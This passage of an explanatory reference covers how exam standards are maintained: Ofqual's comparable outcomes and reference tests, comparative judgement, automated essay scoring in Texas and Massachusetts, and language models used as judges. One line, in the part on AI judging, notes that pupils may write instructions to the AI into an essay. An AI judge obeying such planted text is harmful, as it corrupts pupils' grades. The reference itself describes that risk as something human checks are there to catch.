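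This method can detect when a board gains strong schools and loses weak ones, but not when the pupils within each school change. Suppose the shift from 50/50 to 60/40 in the earlier example happened equally in every school. The primary results would have raised the prediction to 44%, but the schools' old results would leave it at 40%. The method would also hide a decline. A decline was a real possibility in 2025 because, as the Education Policy Institute points out, closures had disrupted this group's first terms at secondary school.

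National results remained stable. FFT Education Datalab noticed a slight, unexpected rise in top grades in 2025, but it was well within what the tolerances allow. In 2026, 67.3% of entries across England, Wales and Northern Ireland got at least a 4 or a C, the same as in 2019, according to LBC's *Top GCSE grades rise but key pass rate returns to pre-pandemic levels* (2026). However, stable grades are weak evidence of stable attainment when the method assumes that each school's pupils are about as able as before.

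The National Reference Test therefore mattered more than usual. In 2025 it showed a significant rise in maths at grade 7 and a significant fall in English at grade 4, but Ofqual required no adjustment. In 2026, over 13,500 pupils from 350 schools took the test, and Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) gives the percentages who would be expected to reach each grade:

| | 2017 | 2026 |
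|---|---|---|
| English language, grade 4 or above | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| English language, grade 7 or above | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Maths, grade 4 or above | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Maths, grade 7 or above | 19.9% | 23.9% |

This time Ofqual made no adjustment in English but required the boards to take the maths results into account, which made the maths boundaries for grades 5 to 9 lower than they would otherwise have been.

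The maths rise of 4 points is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Familiarity with the exam is a better explanation, since only 1.3 points of the rise came after 2019, when Ofqual expected schools to be used to the new GCSE. If the 2019 estimate was about as precise as the others, the 1.3-point rise would not be statistically significant by itself. Ofqual's case depends on the trend over several years and on its checks of the sample and of pupils' motivation. The case is plausible, but weaker than the comparison with 2017 suggests.

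The Department for Education was less cautious in *Maths excellence as thousands achieve high grades at GCSE*, where it announced that over 6,000 more 16-year-olds had reached grade 7 in maths and called this the largest ever rise in standards. Lower grade boundaries produced at least part of that increase, and a larger year group produced another part. If the number of 16-year-olds grew by 1.2% from about 650,000 and the share reaching grade 7 stayed at about 21%, roughly 1,600 more would have reached that grade.

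The decision on English is harder to defend. The fall of 3.8 points is nearly as large as the rise in maths and more than three times its standard error. Ofqual argues there is no clear and sustained downward trend. It also found that pupils reported making less effort on the test than in 2017, although its modelling suggests this explains only part of the fall. Effort is a serious concern because the test doesn't count towards pupils' grades, but lower effort would also have held back the maths scores.

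In 2025, 70.6% of 16-year-olds in England got at least a 4 in English language, according to FFT Education Datalab, and Ofqual described the 2026 results as stable. If the share was about the same in 2026, it was more than 4 points above what the reference test implied. Ofqual's principles call for consistent decisions whether reference test results rise or fall. It also made no adjustment in maths in 2024 or 2025, despite significant rises. If the reference test results in English clearly fall again in 2027, Ofqual would find it difficult to leave grades unadjusted on the same reasoning.

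### Does the method rule out improvement?

Critics object that comparable outcomes assumes there has been no real improvement. Suppose better secondary teaching means that 65% of the high band and 25% of the low band now deserve the grade. With a 60/40 mix, 49% of pupils should get it, but the prediction is still 44% because the matrix is based on earlier pupils' results. The extra 5 points are indistinguishable from the effect of an easier paper. One school can still improve its results, but if the national share stays fixed, its pupils gain grades at the expense of pupils elsewhere.

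The objection became a public row on GCSE results day in August 2026. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, said that because of comparable outcomes about a third of students every year "can't get a grade 4". Amanda Spielman, a former head of Ofqual, called this untrue (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Powell criticised for claim one in three ‘can’t’ pass GCSE English*). The Sutton Trust, an education charity, had made much the same claim as Powell about the 2025 results.

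Ofqual replies that it sets no quota. *Some thoughts on comparable outcomes* (2016) explains that the system allows for changes in the mix of students and that awarding decisions use students' exam work as well as predictions. Examiners can make a case for better grades, and the reference test can show a national improvement in English or maths.

Ofqual is right about the rule, and the 2026 maths decision shows that grades can move, but Powell's claim better describes what usually happens. Anyone who wants to depart from the prediction has to justify it, and needs the strongest evidence in large subjects, where the tolerance is narrowest. Jo-Anne Baird, a former Ofqual board member, told Chantler-Hicks that one would expect little change from year to year in such subjects anyway. That is a good reason to distrust a sudden jump, but a slow improvement can add up to several points over a decade.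 Only English language and maths have a reference test to detect it. In history or biology, the evidence would have to come largely from examiners' views of the work.

Pepe Di'Iasio, who leads the school leaders' union ASCL, wants English and maths exams to measure pupils against a predetermined standard, as a driving test does. This would end the suspicion of a quota, but the exam boards would still have to show that each year's paper was equally hard. Driving examiners can ask for the same manoeuvres every year, but if a maths paper repeated its questions, pupils who had already seen them would have an advantage. The boards would need either a large stock of secret questions or a reliable way to judge whether work at a grade boundary this year is as good as last year's.

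## Comparative judgement: setting old and new scripts side by side

Comparative judgement is a way to decide whether this year's work is as good as last year's. A judge, usually an examiner or a teacher, sees two *scripts* (candidates' completed exam papers) without their marks and says which is better. Many judges compare many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale of quality. If some pairs contain one script from each year, the model can place both years' scripts on the same scale, even though the candidates answered different questions.

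### The model

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, published the underlying theory in 1927. A common modern version is the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the Rasch model but puts a second script in the place of the question:

*probability that A beats B = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))*

Here *a* and *b* are the qualities of the two scripts in logits. As in the Rasch model, an advantage of one logit gives a script a 73% chance of winning, and an advantage of two logits gives it an 88% chance. The difference in quality is estimated from the results. If a new script beats an old one in 15 comparisons out of 20, the odds are 3 to 1, and the estimated difference is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 logits. If two scripts are never compared directly, the difference between them can still be estimated through other scripts that both have been compared with.

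Comparative judgement is attractive mainly because a judge's severity cancels out. Suppose a judge sees every script as *s* logits worse than other judges do. For two scripts of quality *a* and *b*, the difference the judge sees is (*a* − *s*) − (*b* − *s*), which is still *a* − *b*. Even if all the judges have become stricter since last year, they are equally strict towards both scripts, so the shared drift that the many-facet model cannot correct for does not affect the comparison.

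A bias for or against one year's scripts does not cancel out. If judges prefer the newer style of answer, or don't allow enough for a harder paper, they effectively raise or lower every script from that year by the same amount. Comparisons within a year cannot reveal this. In comparisons between years, the model cannot distinguish the bias from a real difference in quality and fits the data just as well as it would without the bias, so reliability can be high even when the judgements are biased.

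### Carrying a grade boundary from one year to the next

Ofqual tested the method in nine GCSE and AS qualifications. (The AS is taken a year before the full A level.) Curcin, Howard and colleagues, in *Improving awarding* (2019), describe a pilot in GCSE media studies with 56 scripts from each of two years. Six judges each ranked 20 packs of six scripts, and each ranking counted as 15 paired comparisons. For each year, the researchers fitted a line relating a script's mark to its judged quality, *x*:

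*first-year mark = 45.45 + 3.80x*

*second-year mark = 50.23 + 3.47x*

The first year's boundary for an A was 57. To carry it over:

1. Find the quality of a first-year script with 57 marks: (57 − 45.45) ÷ 3.80 = 3.04.
2. Find the second-year mark for a script of that quality: 50.23 + 3.47 × 3.04 = 60.8, which rounds to 61.

The other boundaries follow in the same way:

| Grade | First-year boundary | Second-year boundary from judges | Official second-year boundary |
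|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 61 | 62 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 46 |
| F | 24 | 31 | 31 |

Work of the same quality earned 4 to 7 more marks in the second year. The new boundary corrects for this whether the paper was easier or the raters were more lenient. The comparable outcomes method does the same, but it also cancels any real improvement that the pupils' earlier results did not predict. Under comparative judgement, better work earns higher marks without moving the boundary, so more pupils get the grade.

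If the six judges had all overrated the second year's scripts by half a logit, the boundary for an A would have come out 1.7 marks lower, at 59. Before they began, all six said that the first year's paper was harder, which fits the result. (The report's text says the opposite, but its table of the judges' answers agrees with the boundaries.)

### How precise the judges are

*A Rank-Ordering Method for Equating Tests* (Bramley, 2005) introduced the ranking version, using packs of ten scripts from two years of a national English test for 14-year-olds. Curcin and colleagues review the studies that followed. Within packs, an individual judge's rankings often had little relation to the marks, and sometimes correlated negatively with them. When researchers pooled all the judges' rankings over the whole mark range, judged quality and marks correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9. Random rankings gave correlations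 near zero, so the analysis itself was not creating the agreement. One study got the same result whether judges worked at home or met in person.

Ofqual's pilots compared several designs:

| Pilot | Judges | Comparisons per script | Judge-days per paper | Reliability | Width of middle half of boundary estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media studies, ranking | 6 | 32 | 9 | 0.98 | 2–3 marks |
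| English language, ranking | 15 | 22 | about 4 | 0.97 | 2–5 marks |
| Same English papers, pairs | 15 | 20 | 18 | 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 marks |
| English literature, teachers judging pairs | 41 | 12 | about 10 | 0.69–0.76 | 3–7 marks |

The last column comes from resampling the scripts many times and recalculating the boundary. The widest ranges are for the lowest grades.

Ranking took about a fifth as long as judging pairs in English language, and the overall boundaries from the two methods were within 3 marks of each other. However, the comparisons within a ranking are not independent, because a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has automatically ranked A above C. The reliability of the ranking pilots is therefore somewhat overstated.

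Curcin and colleagues argue that the range covering the middle half of the estimates may be a suitable measure of precision, because repeated exercises gave similar results. This is generous, since half of the estimates fall outside that range. The more usual two standard deviations gives a range of 3 marks either way for an A or C in media studies. In the earlier example of an 80-mark paper, each mark moved about 1.7% of pupils across the boundary, so 3 marks would move about 5%, while Ofqual's tolerance in a large subject is 1 percentage point. Comparative judgement on this scale could reveal a large error in the statistical prediction, but it could not choose between neighbouring marks.

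As with rescoring, errors build up if boards set each year's boundary only from the year before. Here the error typically reaches about 4.7 marks after ten years, so boards would do better to compare every later year directly with scripts from one reference year. Unlike anchor items, old scripts don't have to stay secret, although judges may find it harder to allow for differences between papers as the syllabus changes.

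A "pinpointing" pilot, in which judges saw only scripts at or near the grade boundary, failed. Reliability fell to between 0.34 and 0.73, judged quality was almost unrelated to marks, and some of the boundaries were implausible. This is a bad sign for ordinary awarding meetings, where four to six senior examiners typically look at scripts on only 3 to 5 different marks around the suggested boundary. If they struggle to tell neighbouring scripts apart, they have little basis for overruling the statistical prediction. Curcin and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which one such committee failed to notice that the prediction was wrong, although another committee did catch an error.

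### Do judges allow for a harder paper?

Because the questions differ from year to year, judges know which year each script comes from and could favour the newer candidates. Across the pilots, the judges' boundaries were about as likely to be above the official ones as below them, but in English language they were mostly below, which would have given pupils better grades. Curcin and colleagues suggest that pupils' work was recovering after the new GCSE was introduced. This is plausible, since Ofqual's statistical method is designed to cancel such a recovery. But judges who favoured newer scripts or made too much allowance for the second year's papers would have produced the same pattern.

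The judges' opinions don't settle which year's paper was harder. Of the 19 judges who gave a view on one English language paper, nine thought the first year's version was harder, five the second year's, and five saw little difference. Judges can also share preferences that aren't in the mark scheme. In a chemistry study by Bramley, they treated a script with blank answers as about 2 marks worse than one with the same total but wrong answers in place of the blanks. If pupils ran short of time on a new paper and left more blanks, this preference would shift the boundary.

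Most of the early studies could only compare the judges' boundaries with the official ones, which may be wrong. *Evaluating the rank-ordering method for standard maintaining* points out that the method was designed for situations with no known right answer. In *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating*, Benton, Cunningham and colleagues (2020) therefore chose two exam questions whose relative difficulty they could calculate, and tested judges on those.

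Their method, *simplified pairs*, skips the scale of quality. Each pair has one script from each test, and ideally no script appears twice, so the judges' time covers as many scripts as possible. A logistic regression then predicts the judges' choices from the difference in marks:

*log-odds that the new script wins = β₀ + β₁ × (new mark − old mark)*

The estimated difference in difficulty is the difference in marks at which the two scripts are equally likely to be judged better, which is −β₀ ÷ β₁. In an example from sociology, with 289 pairs and five judges, the estimate was −2.6. The new test was harder, because a script from it needed 2.6 fewer marks to look as good as an old one.

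The sociology judges disagreed about the difficulty. One chose the newer script in 67% of pairs and another in 45%, although the researchers had assigned the pairs at random. Some of this gap is chance, but judges can also differ in how much they allow for a harder paper, and comparing two scripts doesn't cancel that difference as it cancels a judge's severity.

For the main experiment, Benton and colleagues used two GCSE English literature questions, one on a play by Priestley and one on a novel by Orwell. The same 145 pupils had answered both, averaging 65.2% on the first and 55.9% on the second, so the second was harder by 9.3 percentage points. Six experienced raters, who did not know these results, each judged 50 pairs. All six chose the answer to the harder question more often than not, and their choices implied a difference of 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 17.0).

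This is good evidence that judges can allow for a large difference in difficulty. It is weaker evidence about the small differences that boards usually have to correct, because the confidence interval is equivalent to about 8 marks on an 80-mark paper. The judges' median times per pair ranged from 1.5 to 8.6 minutes, which suggests a total of roughly 18 hours' work. Slower judges were not noticeably more accurate, so more careful reading might not help much. More pairs would narrow the interval but would not remove an error that all the judges share.

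Later results depended on the subject. In mathematics, *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* reports a close match with statistical equating. In science, according to *Evaluating the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining using comparative judgement*, the judges failed even to identify which exam was harder, so a board that relied on them would have moved its boundary in the wrong direction. The suggested explanation is that the two science tests differed more in content than the tests in the other experiments.

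### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Comparing an excellent script with a terrible one wastes a judge's time, so *adaptive comparative judgement* uses the results so far to pair scripts that seem about equally good. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported an impressive early result, a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 judges.

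The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in estimated quality that does not come from measurement error:

*reliability = (variance of estimates − average error variance) ÷ variance of estimates*

In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment argued that adaptive pairing can inflate this figure. Suppose, as an extreme example, that 100 essays are equally good and judges choose between them by tossing a coin. The first round produces 50 winners and 50 losers. The system then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers. However many rounds follow, the first-round winners will have won every comparison between the two groups, so they will look much better. If the next nine rounds used random pairs instead, the first-round winners would have won only about 59% of the comparisons between the groups, and the apparent gap would shrink to about 0.4 logits. Real systems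 don't separate scripts so completely, but early luck can still exaggerate the differences between scripts and make the judges look more consistent than they are.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) and *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) investigate the problem further. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* (2018) describes a study in which Bramley and Vitello compared adaptive with random pairing on 150 real GCSE essays.

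Defenders accept that there was a problem but think it can be fixed. Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, attributes it to the adaptive part of the algorithm under certain conditions and compares it to the early faults of other inventions, such as the jet engine. RM Compare says in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that the critique made its software stronger and that its results are now "both efficient and genuinely reliable". This may be true, but the company sells the software, and a high reliability coefficient from the same system would not prove the claim.

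A better test is to have two separate panels judge the same scripts and see whether their results agree. Ofqual's pilots included one such test, in English literature, with a panel of examiners and a panel of teachers. If the reliability figures for both panels were right, and both valued the same things, their results should have correlated at about 0.8. The correlations were 0.70 on one paper and 0.60 on the other. Either the reliability figures were too high, even though the pilots did not use adaptive pairing, or the two groups had different ideas of a good essay.

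### Language models as judges of pupils' writing

Comparative judgement has stayed out of routine exam marking because it takes too much time. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* says the cost makes it impractical on a large scale, although the board has used the method to confirm that two sets of GCSE English grade boundaries were at similar standards. Language models could remove much of this cost, and schools have begun to use them.

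No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement for schools, built AI judges into all its national writing projects for the 2025–26 school year. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged 11 to 14 in 177 secondary schools. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions and teachers 10%, and most of the schools did this. Teachers still compared pairs of pieces 133,983 times, so they judged each piece nearly four times on average.

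The company's website puts agreement between AI and human decisions in 2025–26 at 82–83%. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports rates of 80–85% for AI and 85–90% for teachers in English trials, and 77% for AI in a history trial. These figures come from the company or its trials.

An agreement rate also depends on how far apart the paired pieces are in quality. Suppose two judges each follow the model independently. If every pair is 2.2 logits apart, each judge picks the better piece 90% of the time, and they agree on 82% of pairs. At one logit apart, they would agree on only 61%. Comparing AI with teachers is therefore fair only if the pairs each judged were similarly far apart. Overall agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy near a grade boundary, where *OpRaise Report*, a study of AI assessment more generally, found particularly worrying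 discrepancies.

According to *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), language models acting as judges tend to favour the first option and longer texts, and may prefer text from models by the same developer. No More Marking addresses the first bias by having the AI make every decision twice, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*. If the company swaps the order and the model picks the first piece both times, the two decisions cancel. Swapping doesn't correct the bias towards longer texts, because the model can favour the longer piece in either position. AI judging may remove human judges' bias about handwriting, since the model reads a typed transcription.

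Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon of No More Marking told Schools Week that an assessment could run without human judges, but that they would not recommend this routinely. They want teachers to keep checking the AI and reading their pupils' work. No More Marking says that under its recommended split, a human sees every piece twice and can flag problems such as a pupil writing instructions to the AI into an essay. Two readings are too few to grade a piece independently. A review of 49 assessments, cited by Curcin and colleagues, found that even a reliability of 0.7 takes 10 to 14 comparisons. But tens of thousands of human decisions could reveal a consistent bias in the AI if the company looked at the direction of disagreements as well as their number.

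The important comparisons for keeping a standard over time are between this year's work and an earlier year's. An AI judge could make thousands of these cheaply. If a newer model compared both years' work afresh, its general severity would cancel out, but a preference for long answers would not if pupils had started writing more. Suppose the AI and teachers agree on 82% of such pairs. In 11.5% the AI prefers the newer piece and the teachers the older one, and in 6.5% the reverse is true. The AI then chooses the newer piece 5 percentage points more often than teachers do. This could look like an improvement in writing, and the agreement rate would not reveal the problem because it is no lower than usual.

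## Scoring software: acceptance tests and what happens after an update

Automated essay scoring is much older than language models. Michael Williamson's *Validity of Automated Scoring* (2024, a reissue of an article from about 2003) traces it to Ellis Page's work in 1966. ETS has used its engine, e-rater, alongside human raters on the TOEFL, a test of English, and the GRE, a test for graduate admissions. Testing programmes have therefore had years to work out when to accept a scoring engine, but they have published less about what to check when they replace one.

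### Learning the raters' standard

Developers build an engine from responses that people have already scored. Texas documents the process unusually well. For its state tests, known as STAAR, officials gathered 3,000 responses that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring, the Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes what the developers do with scored responses:

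1. The software measures features of each response, such as spelling, grammar, text complexity and paragraphing, as well as features related to its meaning.
2. The developers use 70% of the responses to fit two statistical models that predict the human score from these features.
3. They use another 15% to work out how best to combine the two models.
4. They test the combined engine on the remaining 15%.

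For essays, one model predicts the first rater's score and the other predicts the second's. The engine then gives the most probable total, so step 3 is unnecessary.

An engine built this way is as severe as the people who scored its training essays. If they were 0.2 points too lenient, the engine will be about 0.2 points too lenient for as long as the programme uses it. But an unchanged engine gives the same essay the same score every time, so its severity cannot drift as a rater's can, and it keeps applying the standard of one group of raters in one year. In Texas, the first models for all eight essay questions used in spring 2024 came from a 2022 field test.

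### The acceptance tests

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed the tests that many programmes now apply before they use an engine. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the usual thresholds:

| Test | Threshold | What it catches |
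|---|---|---|
| Agreement between engine and raters | Weighted kappa or correlation of at least 0.70 | Scores only loosely related to the raters' scores |
| Agreement lost compared with two raters | Less than 0.10 | An engine that does badly on a question that people score consistently |
| Standardised mean difference | Less than 0.15 | An engine that is too severe or too lenient on average |

The first threshold comes from squaring the correlation. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so the engine accounts for about half of the variation in scores. An engine with a kappa of 0.75 passes this test, but it fails the second if two raters reach 0.90 on the same question. The third test compares the averages:

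*standardised mean difference = (engine's average − raters' average) ÷ standard deviation of scores*

Texas also requires the engine's exact agreement with the final human score to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two raters.

Agreeing with a rater as well as a second rater does is easier for an engine than it sounds, because the engine can average out the chance errors that individual raters make. Casabianca and colleagues studied a question on which two raters' scores correlated at 0.82. The engine's scores correlated at an estimated 0.99 with the *true score*, the average score a response would get from very many raters. That implies a correlation of about 0.90 between the engine and a single rater, well above the 0.82 between two raters.

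This advantage can hide a serious fault. Suppose raters mark answers right or wrong, and each gives the correct mark 90% of the time, with errors at random. Two raters will agree on 82% of answers. An engine that always gives the correct mark will agree with a rater on 90%. Now suppose the engine gets 10% of answers wrong, all of them from pupils who write in an unusual style. It will still agree with a rater on 82% of answers, as often as a second rater would, but its errors will always fall on the same pupils.

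### Passing on average

A programme can find such faults only by looking at groups of pupils separately. If an engine is 0.05 standard deviations too lenient towards 80% of pupils and 0.35 too severe towards the other 20%, it is only 0.03 too severe overall.

Texas also checks seven groups of pupils separately, using the same limits as for all pupils together. On one tenth-grade reading question, the engine's exact agreement was 4.6 points below that of two human raters, which was within the limit. The shortfall exceeded the limit for boys, at 5.5 points, and for emergent bilingual pupils, who are still learning English, at 5.8. The evidence of a problem specific to bilingual pupils is weak, however, because the standard error of their shortfall is about 0.8 points if about 2,800 of them had two human scores, in line with their share of the sample.

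A better reason to worry about this question is that the engine failed on the responses the developers had held back for testing, where it fell 7.1 points short. It passed only on the full random sample of 45,037 responses, about a quarter of which the developers had used to build the engine. If it matched the raters on more than about 82% of the responses it had learned from, it must have missed the limit on the rest of the sample. The agency correctly concluded that every question met every criterion on the full sample, but a sample that includes training data is too easy a test.

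On a different question, for third-graders, the engine came close to the limit for severity. It averaged 0.91 out of 2 and the raters 0.81, a standardised difference of 0.13. The difference was between 0.11 and 0.15 in all seven groups, so the engine would have failed a stricter group limit of 0.10 in each of them.

An engine can also match the raters' average and still change who passes. For the fifth-grade essay, the engine and the raters gave almost the same average score for ideas, 1.75 and 1.73 out of 6. Kappa was 0.86 and the standardised difference 0.01, both comfortably within the limits. But the scores had different distributions:

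| Score for ideas | Share of essays, raters | Share of essays, engine |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 53% | 62% |
| At least 2 | 44% | 45% |
| At least 4 | 25% | 22% |

Switching from raters to the engine would raise the pass rate by 9 percentage points with a pass mark of 1 and lower it by 3 points with a pass mark of 4. The engine gave fewer zeros and slightly fewer high scores, and the two differences cancelled out in the average score.

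Australian researchers found a more extreme case when they tested an engine for the national writing assessment. On one writing task, the engine met the limits for kappa and average severity on all ten marking criteria, but it never gave the top score on several of them, so a very good writer would have lost marks. Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, in *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, attribute the missing top scores to the small number of top scores in the human data, which is a likely cause.

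### How Texas divides the work

Texas does not rely on the engine alone. In spring 2024 the engine scored 9.69 million responses, and the state sent 28.2% of them to human raters, whose scores replaced the engine's. There were three reasons for sending a response to a rater:

- Officials chose about 9.6% of responses at random, to monitor the engine.
- Another 2.3% had unusual features, such as many words that were absent from the training responses.
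- The remaining 16.4% had low *confidence values*, which estimate how likely the engine's score is to match a human one.

The confidence values identified difficult cases. On short answers, the engine agreed with the human score 87% of the time in the random sample but only 73% in the low-confidence group. Two raters also agreed with each other less often on the low-confidence answers, so some of them were hard for anyone to score. Raters still score all the Spanish-language tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

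The Defender Network reported that some educators complained that more essays were receiving zeros under the new system. The Texas Education Agency pointed out that an earlier redesign of the test had changed the essay questions and their rubrics. A comparison with scores from before the redesign therefore mixes the effects of the new test and the new scoring, and there was no bridge study to separate them.

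The spring 2024 figures give the agency some support. On all eight essay questions, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than raters gave to the same essays. That comparison leaves out the about 10% of essays that got an automatic zero, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or copied at least 80% of their text from the test. Raters can reject such essays too, but the published figures don't show how often they would have. Results from one spring also can't settle complaints about earlier tests.

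### What an update can change

Williamson and colleagues meant their guidelines to cover both new systems and changes to existing ones, so a programme that follows them will repeat the acceptance tests after an update. But these tests compare an engine with human raters, not with the engine it replaces, so two engines that differ considerably can both pass.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The old engine scores essays 0.14 points lower than the raters on average, and the new one scores them 0.14 points higher. Both are within the limit of 0.15, but switching engines raises the average score by 0.28 points without any change in the writing. This is nearly as much as the 0.3-point rise in the state essay scores at the start of this reference.

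The remedy is to score the same essays with both engines. This is much easier than trend rescoring with people, because software can score thousands of old essays quickly and isn't influenced by its earlier scores. If the differences between the two engines' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the mean difference across 10,000 essays has a standard error of 0.006 points. The programme needs to keep a working copy of the old engine, or at least its scores and the essays. It should also compare the engines for each group of pupils and at each pass mark, for the reasons the Texas results illustrate.

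Such a comparison measures the change but can't show which engine is right. To determine that, the programme needs scores from human raters whose severity it has checked against earlier work.

How an update affects pupils also depends on how the programme uses the engine. If the programme averages the engine's score with a rater's, an engine that becomes 0.2 points more lenient raises reported scores by 0.1 points. If the programme reports the rater's score and uses the engine only to select essays for a second reading, the same change mainly affects which essays are selected.

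*Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposes methods for monitoring people and software together over time, so that programmes can detect and correct changes in severity. An unchanged engine provides a fixed point of comparison for the raters. Suppose raters average 3.6 in both spring and autumn, while the engine averages 3.5 in spring and 3.3 in autumn. Because the engine's severity hasn't changed, the autumn essays are probably weaker and the raters 0.2 points more lenient. But the autumn candidates may instead write well in ways the engine doesn't measure.

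If the programme upgraded the engine over the summer, a third explanation is that the new engine is more severe. Rescoring the spring essays with the new engine would test this. If they now average 3.3 instead of 3.5, the upgrade explains the whole difference.

### Retraining every season

Texas updates its engine during every test season. It starts scoring with models built from earlier field tests. In 2024, a few days after testing ended, the developers rebuilt the models using human scores from that season. They then rescored every response with the new models and sent any newly flagged responses to raters. Rescoring everything is a good safeguard, because otherwise pupils' scores might come from different versions of the engine.

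Retraining keeps the engine up to date with how pupils write, and because it uses fresh human scores, the new engine doesn't learn its predecessor's mistakes. But it also picks up any drift in that season's raters. If they were all 0.1 points too lenient in spring 2024, the new engine would be too, including on the 71.8% of responses that no person scored. The acceptance tests would not reveal this, since they compare the engine with the same raters. A state that kept its old engine would avoid this problem, but the engine would gradually become less suited to the essays pupils write.

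Human scores for the tenth-grade essay came back slowly, so the developers had only 2,515 essays and tested the engine on 376. If bilingual pupils wrote a typical share of these, the test included only about 80 of their essays. The retraining data were also mostly responses on which two raters had agreed, which made the raters look more consistent than they were and left out many borderline cases. The agency wants to get human scores sooner in future.

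### A fault that averages would miss

In 2025, the Massachusetts education department confirmed that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had received wrong scores, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The department blamed a temporary technical issue and did not say that an update had caused it. It said the problem affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

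A teacher in Lowell found the problem in July, while districts were checking their preliminary results. One essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and a district official who reread it gave it a 6. The scoring contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays.

People also score 10% of the state's essays as a check on the software. If the faulty essays were spread evenly, about 140 of them were among the 75,000 in that check. Even if each score was 3 points too low, the average would fall by less than 0.006 points and exact agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points. The Lowell official suggested that 10% might be too small a share. A larger share would catch and correct more of the individual errors, but the effect on the averages would be just as small. An alert for every essay on which the engine and the rater differ by several points would probably have exposed the fault sooner.

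### Is agreement with raters enough?

Many writing teachers object to automated scoring no matter how closely it agrees with human raters. Michael Williamson, who did not help write the framework, accepts that software can reliably and cheaply reproduce the scores from one way of reading pupils' work. But he argues that validity depends on how people use a test, including its effects on teaching and learning. If schools start teaching pupils to write for the software, a high kappa is weak evidence that the test is valid. He also criticises his fellow writing teachers for dismissing the technology without engaging with the developers' evidence.

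Copying the raters' faults also raises an engine's agreement with them. If raters give too much credit for length, an engine that does the same will agree with them more closely than one that ignores length.

Casabianca and colleagues address a narrower weakness, which is that agreement with one rater depends partly on that rater's chance errors. They examine a statistic that compares the engine with the true score instead:

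*PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score ÷ variance of true scores)*

PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean-squared error) is 1 when prediction is perfect and 0 when the engine does no better than giving every response the average score. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a PRMSE of only 0.25, although its kappa was 0.86 and its average score was almost exactly right. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. If all three figures came from the same scores, a kappa of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.43, so they may come from different samples or from scores rounded differently. PRMSE also does not correct for errors that raters share, because the true score is itself an average of raters' opinions.

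The Australian study found that the engine's scores on the ten criteria were more closely related to one another than the raters' scores were, because the engine used the same features to predict all ten. The standard tests don't cover this limitation. It had little effect on total scores, but it matters more to teachers who use the separate scores to decide whether a pupil needs help with, say, paragraphing or vocabulary.

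Pupils may also try to trick an engine by copying the reading passage, repeating a paragraph, or padding an essay with long words and complicated sentences. Texas has automatic checks for copying and repetition, and it sends very short essays with surprisingly high scores to expert raters. Padding is harder to detect with simple rules, because sophisticated vocabulary and varied sentences are often signs of good writing.

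Lazendic and colleagues tested deliberate attempts to exploit their engine and report that it was resilient. The company that supplied the engine did most of the study's statistical analyses, so an independent test would be more convincing. The result also applies only to the tricks they tried, and pupils and tutors will have a stronger incentive to find new ones once the scores count.

Acceptance tests can't show how students will write for the engine, because they use essays written before anyone had reason to do so. Having people score a random sample of live essays, as in Texas, gives some protection. If padding becomes common and raters don't reward it, the engine's average score will rise above the raters' average, and retraining the engine on the raters' scores should then reduce the reward for padding.

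## Replacing an AI judge: three studies from 2026

An old and a new AI judge can score the same work, as two versions of a scoring engine can. Three preprints from 2026 used this. One measured how much judges' scores change between versions, one tested whether a conversion table can correct for the change, and one tried to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the work during scoring.

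### Twelve judges on the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had each of 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 essays three times. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The rest were English essays from an older research collection.

On the Brazilian essays, the judges' severity varied by 219 points, from Llama 3.3, which averaged 30 points above the human scores, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 189 below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores, which is not affected by severity, was between 0.47 and 0.56.

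Trained human raters differ much less in severity than AI judges do. On the English essays, two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 judges will be further apart than two raters, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

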